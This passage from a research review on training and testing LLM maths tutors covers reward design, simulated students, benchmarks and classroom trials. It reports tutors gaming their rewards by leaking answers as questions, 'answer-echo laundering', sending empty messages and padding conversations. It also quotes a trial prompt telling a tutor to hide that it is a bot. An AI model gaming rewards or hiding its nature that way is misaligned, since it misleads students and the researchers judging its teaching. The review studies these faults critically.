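On the same scale, GPT-5.1 averaged 85.7 and Gemini 3 Flash 90.4. Experienced teachers also compared whole conversations without knowing which tutor had produced them. They preferred PEARL to the model it started from, by 64% to 31%. But they preferred GPT-5.1 to PEARL by 52% to 38%, and Gemini 3 Flash to PEARL by 56% to 38%.

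The judge that supplied PEARL's rewards scored PEARL at 92.9 and GPT-5.1 at 91.8, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro and the teachers both ranked GPT-5.1 higher. We would expect this if PEARL had learned to produce what its own judge scores highly, as the assistant did in Bai and colleagues' experiment with two reward models. Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't fully independent of PEARL's judge, though, because Chang and colleagues trained the reward judge on labels from Gemini 3 Pro, a closely related model.

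Their judge agreed fairly well with teachers, choosing the conversation they preferred in 82% of 300 pairs. Agreement ranged from 94% for pairs with a clear difference in quality to 69% for close ones. Close pairs matter in training because the eight conversations about a problem all come from the same tutor and may differ only slightly.

### Testing the student without the tutor's words

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, October 2026) criticizes the test used in the λ reward, which Macina and Sachan had worked on. It argues that the reward gives the tutor conflicting incentives. The student answers the same problem with the tutor's messages in view, so the easiest way to raise the solve rate is to tell the student the answer. The penalty has to counteract that incentive, and the result depends on how the two are balanced.

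Their method, EDUARDO, changes the test in two ways. The student gets a new problem that needs the same method, so after a conversation about 3(x+2)=15 the test might be 2(x+5)=18, where x is 4. The researchers also replace everything the tutor wrote with the word "hidden", so the student sees only its own messages. It can reuse a method it explained there, such as "the 3 multiplies both terms, so it's 3x+6", but a message that says only "so x=3" doesn't help with the new problem.

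The student tries the new problem 16 times before any tutoring and 16 times afterwards. If p_pre and p_post are the shares it gets right, and it has improved, the normalised learning gain is

$$g = \frac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}}$$

The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved. Going from 4 correct attempts out of 16 to 10 gives (0.625−0.25)/0.75, or 0.5. Going from 12 to 14 also gives 0.5, because the student had less room to improve. If the student gets worse, the gain is the difference between the two shares of correct attempts.

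The tutor is rewarded for this gain only if the conversation passes two gates, each decided by three votes from an LLM judge. A tutor fails the correctness gate if it says something false, rejects a correct step, or leaves a student's error uncorrected at the end. It fails the handover gate if it states the answer first, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or leaves the student only arithmetic to do. A conversation that fails either gate gets a reward of −0.2, however much the student improved. Long messages and long hidden reasoning reduce positive rewards.

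| | Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues | Macina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test problem | The one they discussed | A new one with the same method |
| What the student can see | The whole conversation | Only its own messages |
| If the tutor leaks | Subtract λ from the reward | Replace the reward with −0.2 |
| If the tutor makes a mistake | No separate penalty | Replace the reward with −0.2 |

The gates are close to the stricter version that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had already tried, but leaking the answer no longer raises the other part of the reward, so developers don't have to find the right λ for each model. Macina and colleagues used one setting for four tutors with 4 to 27 billion parameters. However, a conversation that passes both gates but lowers the student's score by 0.3 gets a reward of −0.3, which is worse than the penalty for giving the answer away. That seems a reasonable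 way to treat a tutor that badly confuses its student.

To find out whether the new test made the handover gate unnecessary, the researchers retrained the 4-billion-parameter tutor several times, leaving out one element each time.

| Version | Learning gain | Conversations with a handover (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31 |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61 |
| Without the new problem | 0.23 | 47 |
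| Without hiding the tutor's messages | 0.24 | 13 |

The gains are almost the same, but without the gates the tutor handed over the solution twice as often. Doing so was no longer rewarded, but it wasn't penalized either, so training didn't discourage it. The version in the last row often used up its word limit on hidden reasoning and sent the student an empty message, so its 13% isn't a success. Macina and colleagues ran each version only once.

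The learning gain is also a coarse measure of tutoring. Even tutors that handed over the answer in 83% to 93% of conversations produced gains of 0.13 to 0.14, while every competent tutor scored between 0.19 and 0.29. Much of the gain seems to come from the student's own attempts, which stay in its notes whatever the tutor does. The largest tutor, EDUARDO-27B, raised its learning gain from 0.22 to 0.29, while its handover rate stayed at 9%.

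The tutor from the λ experiments was among those with high handover rates, at 83%. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had reported far lower figures for all their tutors with a penalty. But the untrained Qwen2.5-7B also went from 29% in their test to 93% in the new one. The difference must therefore come largely from the judge, the prompts and what counts as a leak, so leakage rates from different papers can't be compared directly.

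Macina and colleagues also used 100 moments from TutorMoments, Zhang and colleagues' test of whether help suits the moment. The table gives percentages for a plain prompt first, then for a prompt that explains how the test is scored. Macina and colleagues' scores aren't comparable with Zhang and colleagues' because they used a different simulated student and judge.

| Tutor | Right support when needed | Right challenge when ready | Avoided helping too much |
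|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 60 → 90 | 31 → 60 | 52 → 81 |
| EDUARDO-27B | 96 → 98 | 44 → 67 | 76 → 86 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 85 → 94 | 40 → 79 | 71 → 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83 → 98 | 48 → 92 | 67 → 97 |

With the plain prompt, EDUARDO-27B matched or beat much larger commercial models on support and over-helping. The detailed prompt improved the untrained model about as much as training did, and it put the commercial models ahead on challenge and over-helping. Training removes the need to write that prompt, and the trained tutor does much less hidden reasoning before it replies.

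The reward doesn't specify any teaching moves, so the moves that became more common show what it encourages. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9% to 22% of the tutor's moves, and guiding questions rose from 23% to 41%. Explanations fell from 19% to 4%, and requests to work independently disappeared. Each conversation covers only one problem, so asking the student to try the next one alone can't increase the reward. The training therefore removed a defining part of scaffolding, which is withdrawing support as the learner improves.

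### How tutors game the reward

A tutor model in training repeats whatever scored well, even when that isn't what the researchers meant by teaching. The three projects ran into several such shortcuts.

The simplest way for a tutor to give away an answer without stating it is to break it into fragments and pose them as questions. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that tutors with little or no penalty asked things like "2+3=?", which is like asking "What is 3 times 2?" in the bracket problem. Macina and colleagues' handover judge therefore treats a question that contains the key step as if the tutor had stated it.

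Hiding the tutor's messages allows another trick, which Macina and colleagues call "answer-echo laundering". The tutor says that the first line should be 3x+6=15 and asks the student to repeat it. Because the line is now in the student's message, it remains visible in the test. The correctness gate now also fails tutors that dictate. In a different shortcut, the tutor wrote nearly empty messages and earned the reward for whatever the student managed alone, so the gate fails tutors that make no attempt to teach.

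A tutor can also raise its scores by making conversations longer. When Chang and colleagues first applied reinforcement learning, the average conversation grew from 6.8 rounds to 16.7, and the scores for guidance and reflection rose sharply. More rounds give a tutor more chances to ask a reflective question, but a real student might leave before the end. Rounding the scores to five levels and subtracting a small penalty for each extra round brought the average back to 6.9 rounds. The guidance score fell by about five points, which suggests that part of the earlier score had come from length.

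Each of these remedies is a rule that someone wrote after noticing a trick. Macina and colleagues also read conversations and had a separate judge estimate how much of the work the student had done. Checks like these are the best chance of catching a shortcut that the reward misses, because the score can rise either when the tutor teaches better or when it gets better at exploiting the reward.

### Can a language model stand in for a student?

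All these rewards depend on how the simulated student reacts, and it can mislead in ways that are hard to see from the scores.

One problem with simulated students is feigned confusion. If a developer tells a capable model to act like a child who can't expand brackets, it may rewrite 3(x+2)=15 as 3x+2=15 and then, after any hint, say "Oh, the 3 multiplies both!" The tutor gets credit for teaching something the model already knew. A related problem is leaked competence, when the model uses knowledge that its character isn't supposed to have. It might solve the test problem because it could already do so before the tutoring.

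Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues and Macina and colleagues avoided much of this by using a weak model and not asking it to feign mistakes or confusion. When Llama gets a problem wrong, it really can't solve it reliably. But it struggles with different things than a child does. One of Macina and colleagues' test problems, which come from the same collection as their training problems, is to find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085. A tutor that learns to help Llama with problems like that may learn little about helping a 12-year-old who forgets to multiply the second term. Both prompts also tell the student model that it will be tested and should cooperate with the teacher, but not every 12-year-old cooperates.

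Llama doesn't learn in the ordinary sense either. Its weights never change, so anything it seems to learn depends on the text in front of it and doesn't carry over to the next conversation. It also can't forget a method overnight or get bored with the tenth question.

A judge that shares the simulator's biases can hide such problems. In PEARL, the tutor and the simulated student were built on the same Qwen3 model, and the judge on another model from that family. If all three tend to write tidy, complete explanations, the student will produce them, the tutor will encourage them and the judge will reward them. The tutor may then never have been trained on anything like the "idk the x?" that a real student might write.

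According to Adak and colleagues, a 2026 study by Alexander Scarlatos and three co-authors found that simulated students differed from real ones in the mistakes they made, how they learned, and what they did with their turns, such as asking, guessing or explaining. Teachers in a 2025 study by Daria Martynova and colleagues also noticed that simulated students' attentiveness, language and emotions were unrealistic.

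Chang and colleagues tested their simulator on 1,000 real tutoring conversations from the learning platform Eedi. They cut each one off just before a student's message and had the simulator write that message instead. Human experts could tell the real message from the simulated one 61.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figures for two older simulators were 63.3% and 65.3%, so the more elaborate design made simulated messages only slightly harder to detect. Its students' behaviour was more varied, with frustration or loss of interest in 2.9% of their turns, while the older simulators' students never showed either.

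One remedy is to test a tutor on students that weren't used in its training. PEARL's scores rose by 11 to 15 points with each of three simulators, so it hadn't simply learned the habits of one. But those scores seem to come from PEARL's own judge, which leaves the shared biases in place. Macina and colleagues used both an unfamiliar student and an unfamiliar judge for TutorMoments.

Other researchers have based simulators on real data, such as a student's past answers or estimates of the student's ability and each problem's difficulty. Adak and colleagues warn that more detail doesn't guarantee more realism, and that a simulator can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. A simulator that predicts which problems students will get wrong could help a teacher set a test, but one used to train a tutor also has to react to different kinds of help as a real student would.

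Researchers could check whether a simulated student responds to help as real students do. They could collect real conversations in which students wrote 3x+2=15 and then got either a hint or a worked example, and count how many in each group corrected the line. The simulated student should correct it about as often as the real students after each kind of help. If it corrects the line after every hint while half of the real students stay stuck, a tutor trained on it will learn to hint when it should explain. Chang and colleagues' comparison with Eedi came closest to such a check, but it tested only whether a message looked real.

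## What carries over from general assistants and what tuning costs

A developer who can't run thousands of simulated conversations can prompt a general assistant to tutor, which may be enough. If the assistant tutors poorly, the developer could train it with an existing reward model, provided that a reward model built on ordinary preferences scores good teaching highly. Training can also weaken other skills, and a tutor that gives better hints but makes more algebra mistakes isn't clearly an improvement.

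### How benchmarks score a tutor

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tests models as tutors on seven tasks. Five have reference answers: solving a word problem, breaking a solution into guiding questions, judging whether a student's solution is right, finding its first wrong step, and solving a problem after reading a student's wrong attempt. In the other two, the model writes the next reply in a conversation led by a human teacher, once with a simple prompt and once with a prompt that lists good teaching habits. A small reward model then compares each reply with the teacher's, and the tutor's score is the share of its replies that are rated better.

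The table gives some of the 2025 results as percentages.

| Model | Solves problems alone | Solves them after a wrong attempt | Beats the teacher, simple prompt | Beats the teacher, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 | 13 | 64 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91 | 19 | 63 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 84 | 50 | 82 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 94 | 74 | 64 | 68 |
| SocraticLM (7B) | 73 | 23 | 39 | 39 |
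| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 88 | 49 | 6 | 7 |

(The paper's text lists GPT-4o mini among the models tested, but its results say GPT-4o.)

A model can score above 50% without teaching better than a person, because the reward model learned to give higher scores to questions and hints and lower scores to replies that contain steps of the solution. A tutor that always asks questions can therefore outscore a teacher who had good reason to explain.

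*Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) introduces MRBench, a benchmark of 1,596 tutor replies to 192 maths conversations in which a student has made a mistake or is confused. People labelled each reply on eight qualities: whether it identifies the mistake, shows where it is, reveals the final answer, gives useful guidance, makes the next step clear, fits the conversation, encourages the student and sounds human.

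The bracket question (reply B) does well on most of these. The full solution (reply A) reveals the answer and doesn't mention the student's first line. Maurya and colleagues treat revealing the answer as a fault because most of their conversations are short, so the student has had little chance to try again. That reasoning doesn't apply to a student who has already failed several times. The annotators had postgraduate degrees in computer science. The researchers didn't require teaching experience because they thought it was enough to judge replies as a potential user would.

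Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released TutorBench in 2025. TutorBench has 1,490 prompts and 15,220 scoring criteria, and the model replies after at most a short, fixed conversation (Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues, 2026, *SIT-Eval*). An LLM judge checks each reply against criteria written for that prompt, so the standard can vary with what the student needs. No model scored above 56% when Scale AI published the benchmark.

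Scores for 2026 models come mostly from newer tests such as TutorMoments, where Claude Opus 4.8 did well with a detailed prompt. Students who refuse to work or lose their temper are harder to help. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) builds 923 dialogues from published case studies of students with learning and behavioural difficulties. The best of 11 models met a scoring criterion in only 55.8% of the cases where it had to write its own reply. Models were better at picking a suitable strategy from a list than at carrying one out.

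High scores on several benchmarks are weaker evidence of good teaching than they seem. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) compared the criteria in four benchmarks, including MathTutorBench, and found that they describe much the same behaviour in different terms. If that behaviour is not good teaching, a tutor could still score well on all four.

### Do better problem-solvers teach better?

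Macina and colleagues' figures give little support for their conclusion that subject expertise and teaching ability generally trade off. Across the eight models they tested, the correlation between solving problems and beating the teacher with the simple prompt is about −0.06, or practically none. The apparent trade-off comes largely from Qwen2.5-Math, which its developers trained to produce solutions. LearnLM was the best solver and tied for the best teaching score.

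The weakest solver, Llama 3.2 3B, tied with it. The tie reflects how the score works more than the model's ability. The reward model rates the quality of guidance without separately checking the maths, so a tutor could score well by asking an excellent question about the wrong step.

The column for wrong attempts shows why a tutor's ability to solve problems matters in a conversation. Llama 3.1 70B solved 91% of problems alone but only 19% after reading a student's mistaken work. The two tasks used different selections of problems, but the size of the drop suggests that the student's mistake often misled the model. GPT-4o's score fell much less. If the tutor accepts the student's mistaken equation, 3x+2=15, and gets x=13/3, even skilful questioning won't lead her to the correct answer, x=3.

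GPT-4o was poor at checking students' work. It scored 0.67 on F1, which combines the share of reported mistakes that are real with the share of real mistakes that the model reports. Half of the solutions contained a mistake, so a program that reported a mistake in every solution would also score 0.67. LearnLM scored highest, at 0.75.

Newer research shows the same gap between solving and teaching. *From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models did very well on tasks with checkable solutions but struggled to apply teaching principles such as challenging the student and giving feedback. A good tutor needs to be able to solve the problem, but a model that can solve it may still speak at the wrong time.

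### Do general reward models recognise good teaching?

Macina and colleagues tested reward models on 482 examples in which an expert teacher had improved a novice tutor's reply. The novices tended to correct mistakes by giving the answer, while the experts gave hints or asked for more explanation. A reward model passes an example if it scores the expert's version higher, so random guessing would pass 50% of them.

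General reward models that rank highly on ordinary chat benchmarks did only slightly better than guessing. LLM judges stayed below 70% accuracy, even when the prompt spelled out the teaching criteria. The researchers' own reward model, which has only 1.5 billion parameters but was trained on teaching data, reached 84%.

This result complicates the argument that ordinary feedback favours complete answers. A reward model that reliably rated complete answers above hints would have picked the novice's response and scored well below 50%. These models seem to barely distinguish between the two, so a developer who used one to train a tutor would get a weak and noisy signal about teaching.

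Data quality mattered more than quantity. The small reward model got 60% right when trained on 22,000 pairs that used automatically generated guiding questions, but 80% when trained on 4,500 pairs based on people's MRBench labels. Adding 3,600 pairs from conversations with human teachers raised that to 84%.

The researchers also tried telling the reward model how much better one reply was than the other. They subtracted a margin, m, inside the usual loss:

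$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

Here m is the number of extra desirable qualities in the preferred reply. Suppose the bracket question has five and the full solution has two, so m is 3. If the reward model scores the bracket question higher by 1, the loss is 2.13 instead of the usual 0.31, so training pushes the scores further apart. In the experiment, the margin nearly tripled the average gap between scores but barely changed accuracy, which was 79% with the margin and 80% without it.

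Choosing the better of two replies is easier than saying what is good or bad about one. Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues (2025) organised a competition, described in *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment*, in which more than 50 teams tried to predict people's labels for tutors' replies. Their systems labelled each reply "yes", "to some extent" or "no" for each of four MRBench qualities. The main score averaged F1 over the three labels, so rare labels counted as much as common ones. The table gives percentages, and the best F1 and best accuracy can come from different systems.

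| Quality | Best F1 | Best accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the mistake | 72 | 88 | 74 |
| Shows where it is | 60 | 77 | 58 |
| Gives useful guidance | 58 | 71 | 53 |
| Makes the next step clear | 71 | 76 | 49 |

An accuracy of 88% for identifying mistakes is less impressive given that a system could get 74% by always answering "yes". Guidance was the hardest quality to grade. The middle label caused much of the difficulty, and merging it with "yes" raised the best F1 scores to between 79% and 92%. People don't fully agree on these labels either, with a kappa of about 0.65.

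In the hardest conversation, a family of seven shares 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies. The student correctly works out that each person gets 6, 9 and 3, but then rejects this because everyone is supposed to get "the same number of each dessert". GPT-4 told the student that the numbers were correct and explained the wording. Annotators marked that reply "no" on all four qualities, and the human expert in the data said the answer should be 18. A grader trained on such labels may learn the annotators' reading of an ambiguous question.

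The systems' output also differed from the labels on 37% of the human expert's replies, compared with 20% of GPT-4's, so the systems were less reliable on expert teaching, the kind developers most want to copy.

Two graders that both seem sensible can disagree sharply about a single quality. In Petukhova and colleagues' study, GPT-5 rated 76% of its own factually correct replies as making the student's next step clear, while a small grader trained for the purpose rated 20% that way. GPT-5 often gave the full solution, which shows the student what to do but leaves her no work to do herself. The small grader agreed with people's preferences between whole replies slightly more than GPT-5 did (kappa of 0.52 against 0.44). Petukhova and colleagues also note that the labels of Prometheus 2, a model built for judging other models, often correlated negatively with people's labels on MRBench.

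### The cost of learning from students' mistakes

Tutoring transcripts contain many false statements, because students make mistakes. In *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model*, Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk (2024) studied how learning from these statements affects a language model. They trained copies of Vicuna, an open chat model, to predict what the student would say next in 648 dialogues about college biology. As a control, they trained other copies to predict the tutor's words in the same dialogues.

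The table gives percentages for the 7-billion-parameter version. ARC tests reasoning with school science questions, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| Model | Average of seven tests | ARC | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 53.2 | 50.3 | 51.0 |
| Trained on the tutor's words | 61.0 | 52.1 | 52.3 | 51.3 |
| Trained on the student's words | 55.4 | 40.6 | 36.9 | 50.8 |
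| Trained on the student's words, with markers | 58.0 | 45.5 | 44.8 | 51.5 |

The control model kept its average score, so the damage came from imitating the student. The control model did get worse at writing short truthful answers, where its word-overlap score against the reference answers fell from 49.7 to 42.7. Adak and colleagues summarise the study more broadly, as showing that training on student-tutor dialogue hurts factuality and reasoning.

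The stable MMLU score suggests that the model retained its factual knowledge, but it may have learned to answer questions as a confused student would. Sonkar and colleagues propose a remedy that fits this explanation. They put a special marker before and after every student message in the training data so that the model could learn to associate mistakes with the markers. This recovered about half of the average loss for the 7-billion-parameter model and about a third for a larger version.

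Sonkar and colleagues object to the seemingly simpler option of using separate models for the tutor and the student, because students hold misconceptions that contradict one another. One student might turn 3(x+2) into 3x+2, while another writes x+6. If a model can't represent contradictory rules, each consistent set of misconceptions needs its own student model, and the number of models could become very large. But the argument depends on that assumption, which they hypothesize but don't test. Language models routinely write characters who disagree, and the partial success of the markers suggests that context can keep some of the mistakes separate.

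A developer who only needs a tutor can avoid most of this problem by not training the model to write the student's messages. Those messages stay in the conversation so the tutor can respond to them, but training never rewards the model for producing 3x+2=15. Petukhova and colleagues trained their tutors this way, as did Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues in their reinforcement learning. The problem matters more to developers of simulated students, because those models need to make realistic mistakes. No direct replication with current models seems to have appeared, so the size of the problem in those models is unknown.

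Training a model on tutors' words can weaken its ability to solve problems and check students' work. Macina and colleagues tested SocraticLM, a version of Qwen2.5-Math trained on tutoring data. The training raised the share of replies that beat the teacher's from 6% to 39%, but the share of problems the model solved fell from 88% to 73%. It learned to keep asking friendly questions, while its F1 for spotting wrong solutions fell from 0.43 to 0.05, which means it almost never caught one. Reinforcement learning did much less damage to general ability in Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tests, so these losses aren't inevitable.

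### Other subjects, languages and longer conversations

Most of these results concern maths problems with one numerical answer, which suit researchers because a program can check an answer like x = 3 instantly. No program can check a history essay in the same way. A tutor that helps a student argue that the Treaty of Versailles caused the Second World War has to judge evidence and structure, and another good tutor might help her argue the opposite. Researchers would have to replace the solve rate with a judgement of the essay, which brings back all the problems with graders.

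General skill transfers unevenly even in programming, which is closer to maths. *CSTutorBench* (2026) tested 11 models with 4 to 120 billion parameters as tutors for children who program VEX educational robots by joining blocks of code. The proportion of accurate replies ranged from 41% to 94%. Weaker models invented functions for blocks or misdescribed how sensors behave. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 77% overall, while a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model made for coding scored 52%.

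A revised prompt improved the models' tone, formatting and focus on the student's problem, but barely changed their accuracy. An instruction to be accurate doesn't explain what an unfamiliar block does, though a manual in the prompt might. The benchmark has only 17 questions, so the ranking of individual models is uncertain.

Kochmar and colleagues' competition and most of the tests above use only English. In 2025, Vansh Gupta and colleagues tested models in several languages, including Hindi and Czech, on educational tasks such as tutoring and identifying misconceptions. The models often did worse than in English, especially in languages with less training data, so a school that teaches in Telugu can't assume that a good English score applies to its students.

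Language tutoring also makes drift easy to see. Adak and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mina Almasi and Ross Deans Kristensen-McLachlan, in which tutors prompted to match a learner's level drifted from it over long conversations. A tutor told to use beginners' Spanish might begin with short sentences in the present tense and later use the subjunctive. These harder sentences then become part of the text it continues, which may make its next reply harder still.

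In maths, most general models scored lower on teaching in longer conversations. With the simple prompt, Llama 3.1 70B beat the teacher 63% of the time in shorter conversations and 49% in longer ones. LearnLM stayed level, at 64% and 66%. Macina and colleagues suggest that specialised tutors keep their teaching ability for longer, but one of them, SocraticLM, fell from 39% to 28%. Even the longer conversations averaged fewer than six turns, much shorter than an ordinary tutoring session.

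### Prompting or tuning

The best argument for prompting is that a strong general model with good instructions can beat a specialised tutor. On MathTutorBench, a detailed prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 50% to 82%, above LearnLM's 68%. GPT-4o still led in longer conversations, by 70% to 67%.

Mussabayev and colleagues offer a closer comparison, using a simulated student that takes one of nine actions at each turn, such as getting stuck, changing the subject or giving an ambiguous answer. All nine are equally likely, so that unusual situations are properly covered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges the tutor's reply against whichever of 12 teaching rules apply. The short prompt tells the tutor to guide without revealing the solution, and the full prompt contains all 12 rules.

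| Tutor | Rules followed with the short prompt (%) | Rules followed with the full prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 82 |
| GPT-5 | 75 | 62 |

A 7-billion-parameter SocraticLM scored 64%, better than Qwen2.5-7B with either prompt. This suggests that tuning helps a small model more than instructions do, although the paper doesn't make clear whether SocraticLM was tuned from exactly that Qwen model. Three of the four larger models beat SocraticLM with only the short prompt, and nearly all of them did with the full one.

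The full prompt in effect gives the tutors the grading criteria, so some improvement was likely. GPT-5 declined because 265 of its 650 replies were empty. The choice of judge also affected the results, with Claude leading Gemini by 9 points when Claude was the judge and by 5 when a Gemini model was.

No tutor reliably asked what a student meant when her message was ambiguous. A student who writes "I moved the 2" may have subtracted it from both sides or carried it out of the bracket, and the tutor needs to know which. SocraticLM asked for clarification in 2% of such cases, and Mussabayev and colleagues point out that its training data, a large set of tutoring dialogues, lacked examples of tutors doing so. The full prompt, which included a sentence about asking for clarification, raised Claude's rate from 2% to 47%, though repeated runs averaged 38%.

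Prompts have weaknesses that a short test may miss. A model can follow them less closely as a conversation gets longer, and a developer has to know what to write. Training can make good behaviour the default, as it did for EDUARDO-27B. Tuning also makes sense for a school that wants to run a small model on its own computers, perhaps to keep pupils' data private.

Giving the model better information corrects some faults more effectively than constitutional AI or RLHF. Petukhova and colleagues' tuned Qwen3-8B was factually correct in 48% of replies when it saw only the conversation. A version trained and tested with the right solution and a note on whether the student was correct reached 60%. For an equation like 3(x+2)=15, a separate program can often supply both the solution and the note, so the tutoring model only has to work out how to help.

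For a school that can use a leading model, the evidence favours starting with a detailed prompt and a checked solution, and tuning only if the tutor still fails in long conversations. That advice could change, because few studies compare the same large model before and after tuning with equally good prompts. Google's comparison of LearnLM with Gemini 1.5 Pro came closest, with mixed results. The distinction between general and specialised models is also less clear now that Google has built LearnLM's teaching data into Gemini.

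Developers often combine tuning with prompting. In the UK classroom trial described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, LearnLM received a long prompt that asked for short, Socratic messages and included the student's diagnosed misconception. The prompt also told it not to let students know that it was a bot, which is hard to reconcile with honesty. That line is much easier to find and delete than a habit of pretending to be human learned in training would be.

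## Whether students learn more

A tutor can do well on every test described so far without any student learning from it, because those tests use LLM judges to rate its replies, simulated students to answer its questions, and teachers to say which transcript they prefer. Researchers have to let real students use the tutor and then test them without it to find out whether the student who wrote 3x+2=15 can solve 2(x+5)=16 alone next week.

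Few studies have done this. Adak and colleagues classified 88 studies of language-model tutors, published by the end of August 2026, by the strongest claim about learners that each could support. The table shows the five levels they used, with examples from the bracket problem.

| Rung | Kind of evidence | Example | Studies that stop here |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | A component or reply works | The tutor detects that she didn't multiply the 2 | 12 |
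| E2 | The teaching looks good | Teachers rate the bracket question highly | 49 |
| E3 | The task or conversation goes better | Her next line is 3x+6=15 | 17 |
| E4 | Real learners' gains are measured | She takes a test without the tutor | 9 |
| E5 | Transfer or delayed retention is measured | She takes the test a week later, or tries a new kind of problem | 1 |

Only ten of the 88 studies (11%) measured human learning. Simulated students' learning gains don't count, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' reinforcement learning work is coded E3.

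Many of the 88 studies built a grader or a simulator and never claimed to improve learning, so the 11% isn't a failure rate. Of the 34 that reported some effect on a learner or a task, ten measured learning. A high rung doesn't mean a good study or a good result. One E4 study, of the tutor Ruffle&Riley, found more engagement but no significant short-term advantage over reading.

Adak and colleagues found their studies by searching the main research venues and following citations, so the sample isn't random. Most of the studies concern maths, programming and other subjects with answers that are easy to check. The 88 studies don't include the Turkish school trial or the main trial of Google's LearnLM.

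Their coding also marks only one of the ten studies that measured learning as using training specific to tutoring. In that study, the training went into a program that chose practice problems, and the chatbot was a general model with a prompt. The coding has at least one mistake, since it lists Pisan's tutor as having such training although he left the model unchanged. But if the coding is right about these ten studies, none of them tested a language model tuned to teach.

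### A tuned tutor with a teacher checking it

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes a trial of LearnLM that Google and the learning platform Eedi ran in maths classes at five British secondary schools in May and June 2025. The 165 students were 13 to 15 years old. Whenever a student got the first question in a short unit wrong, the platform offered help. For 91 students, this was a pre-written hint about the misconception behind their answer. The other 74 chatted with a tutor, which the platform randomly selected each time to be either a human or LearnLM. Seventeen qualified teachers did the human tutoring and also supervised LearnLM, so a teacher could edit or replace each of its messages before the student saw it.

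Google fine-tuned this version of LearnLM from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and it also had a detailed prompt. The table gives success rates as percentages, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. Given the data and the statistical model, each true rate has a 95% chance of being within its interval.

| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the same question right on the second try | 65.4 [63.8–66.9] | 91.2 [88.5–93.6] | 93.0 [90.4–95.3] |
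| Gets any later question in the unit right | 86.8 [85.7–88.0] | 94.9 [92.6–96.8] | 95.4 [93.1–97.1] |
| Gets the first question of the next unit right | 56.2 [54.2–58.2] | 60.7 [55.8–65.4] | 66.2 [61.1–71.2] |

Both kinds of chat were much better than a hint at correcting the immediate mistake. The last row is the closest to a test of learning, because the student faces a new topic before getting any help with it. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors there was 5.5 percentage points, but the interval for that difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4, which includes zero. The paper puts the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%. A reader of Eedi's newsletter objected that the intervals for the two kinds of tutor overlap, but the interval for the difference is the better guide, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear.

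Because teachers reviewed LearnLM's drafts, it is hard to say how well it would tutor alone. They sent 74.4% of the drafts unchanged and edited or rewrote the other 926. Pacing was the most common reason for edits, accounting for 44% of them. LearnLM kept asking questions after students had run out of patience, and one teacher described it continuing to explore a correct answer with a child who just wanted to leave. A model tuned to ask questions is especially likely to have this fault. The teachers corrected it before students saw the messages, and more students might have given up if they hadn't.

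The trial's count of five factual errors in 3,617 drafts may be too low, because the teachers looked for errors only among the messages they had changed. Any mistake they approved without noticing wouldn't count. No More Marking points out that the trial also gave no error rate for the human tutors.

LearnLM's apparent advantage could come from something other than better teaching. According to Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026), students had longer conversations with the supervised AI than with a human alone. Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, credited the detailed records the model received of what each student had studied over the previous 20 weeks, which she said was too much for a human tutor to take in. But the trial might also understate the advantage. Some teachers said they had picked up ideas from LearnLM's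 drafts, and they may have used those ideas when tutoring alone.

The main gap in the evidence on tuning is that no student worked with the original Gemini 2.0 Flash under the same prompt and supervision, so the teaching data may have produced all of LearnLM's advantage or none of it.

### When most students ignore the tutor

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports the most negative recent result, from a study of 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. Half of the instructors, chosen at random, added an AI study assistant to their courses in autumn 2025. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and used materials the instructors had selected, so it seems to have been a general model with a prompt.

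Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had access to the assistant, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile. The estimated loss was larger for students who were the first in their family to attend university. Participation on the university's learning platform was also 0.90 standard deviations lower in sections with access.

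Grades fell among students with access to the assistant, even though few of them used it. Playtech's *AI la facultate*, a Romanian news report on the study, puts the share who tried it at 14.63%, and about 40% of those had only one session. It gives the drop in grades as 4.12 points out of 100. If only users had lost marks, they would have had to lose an average of 4.12/0.1463, or about 28 points. A few sessions with a chatbot are very unlikely to do that much damage, so bad tutoring is unlikely to be the main explanation.

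Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost, who co-wrote the study, suggests another explanation in Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026). Having an official assistant may have led students to think AI was acceptable in general, and so to use other chatbots. That would fit the lower participation and the signs that students went to fewer office hours, but it remains a guess.

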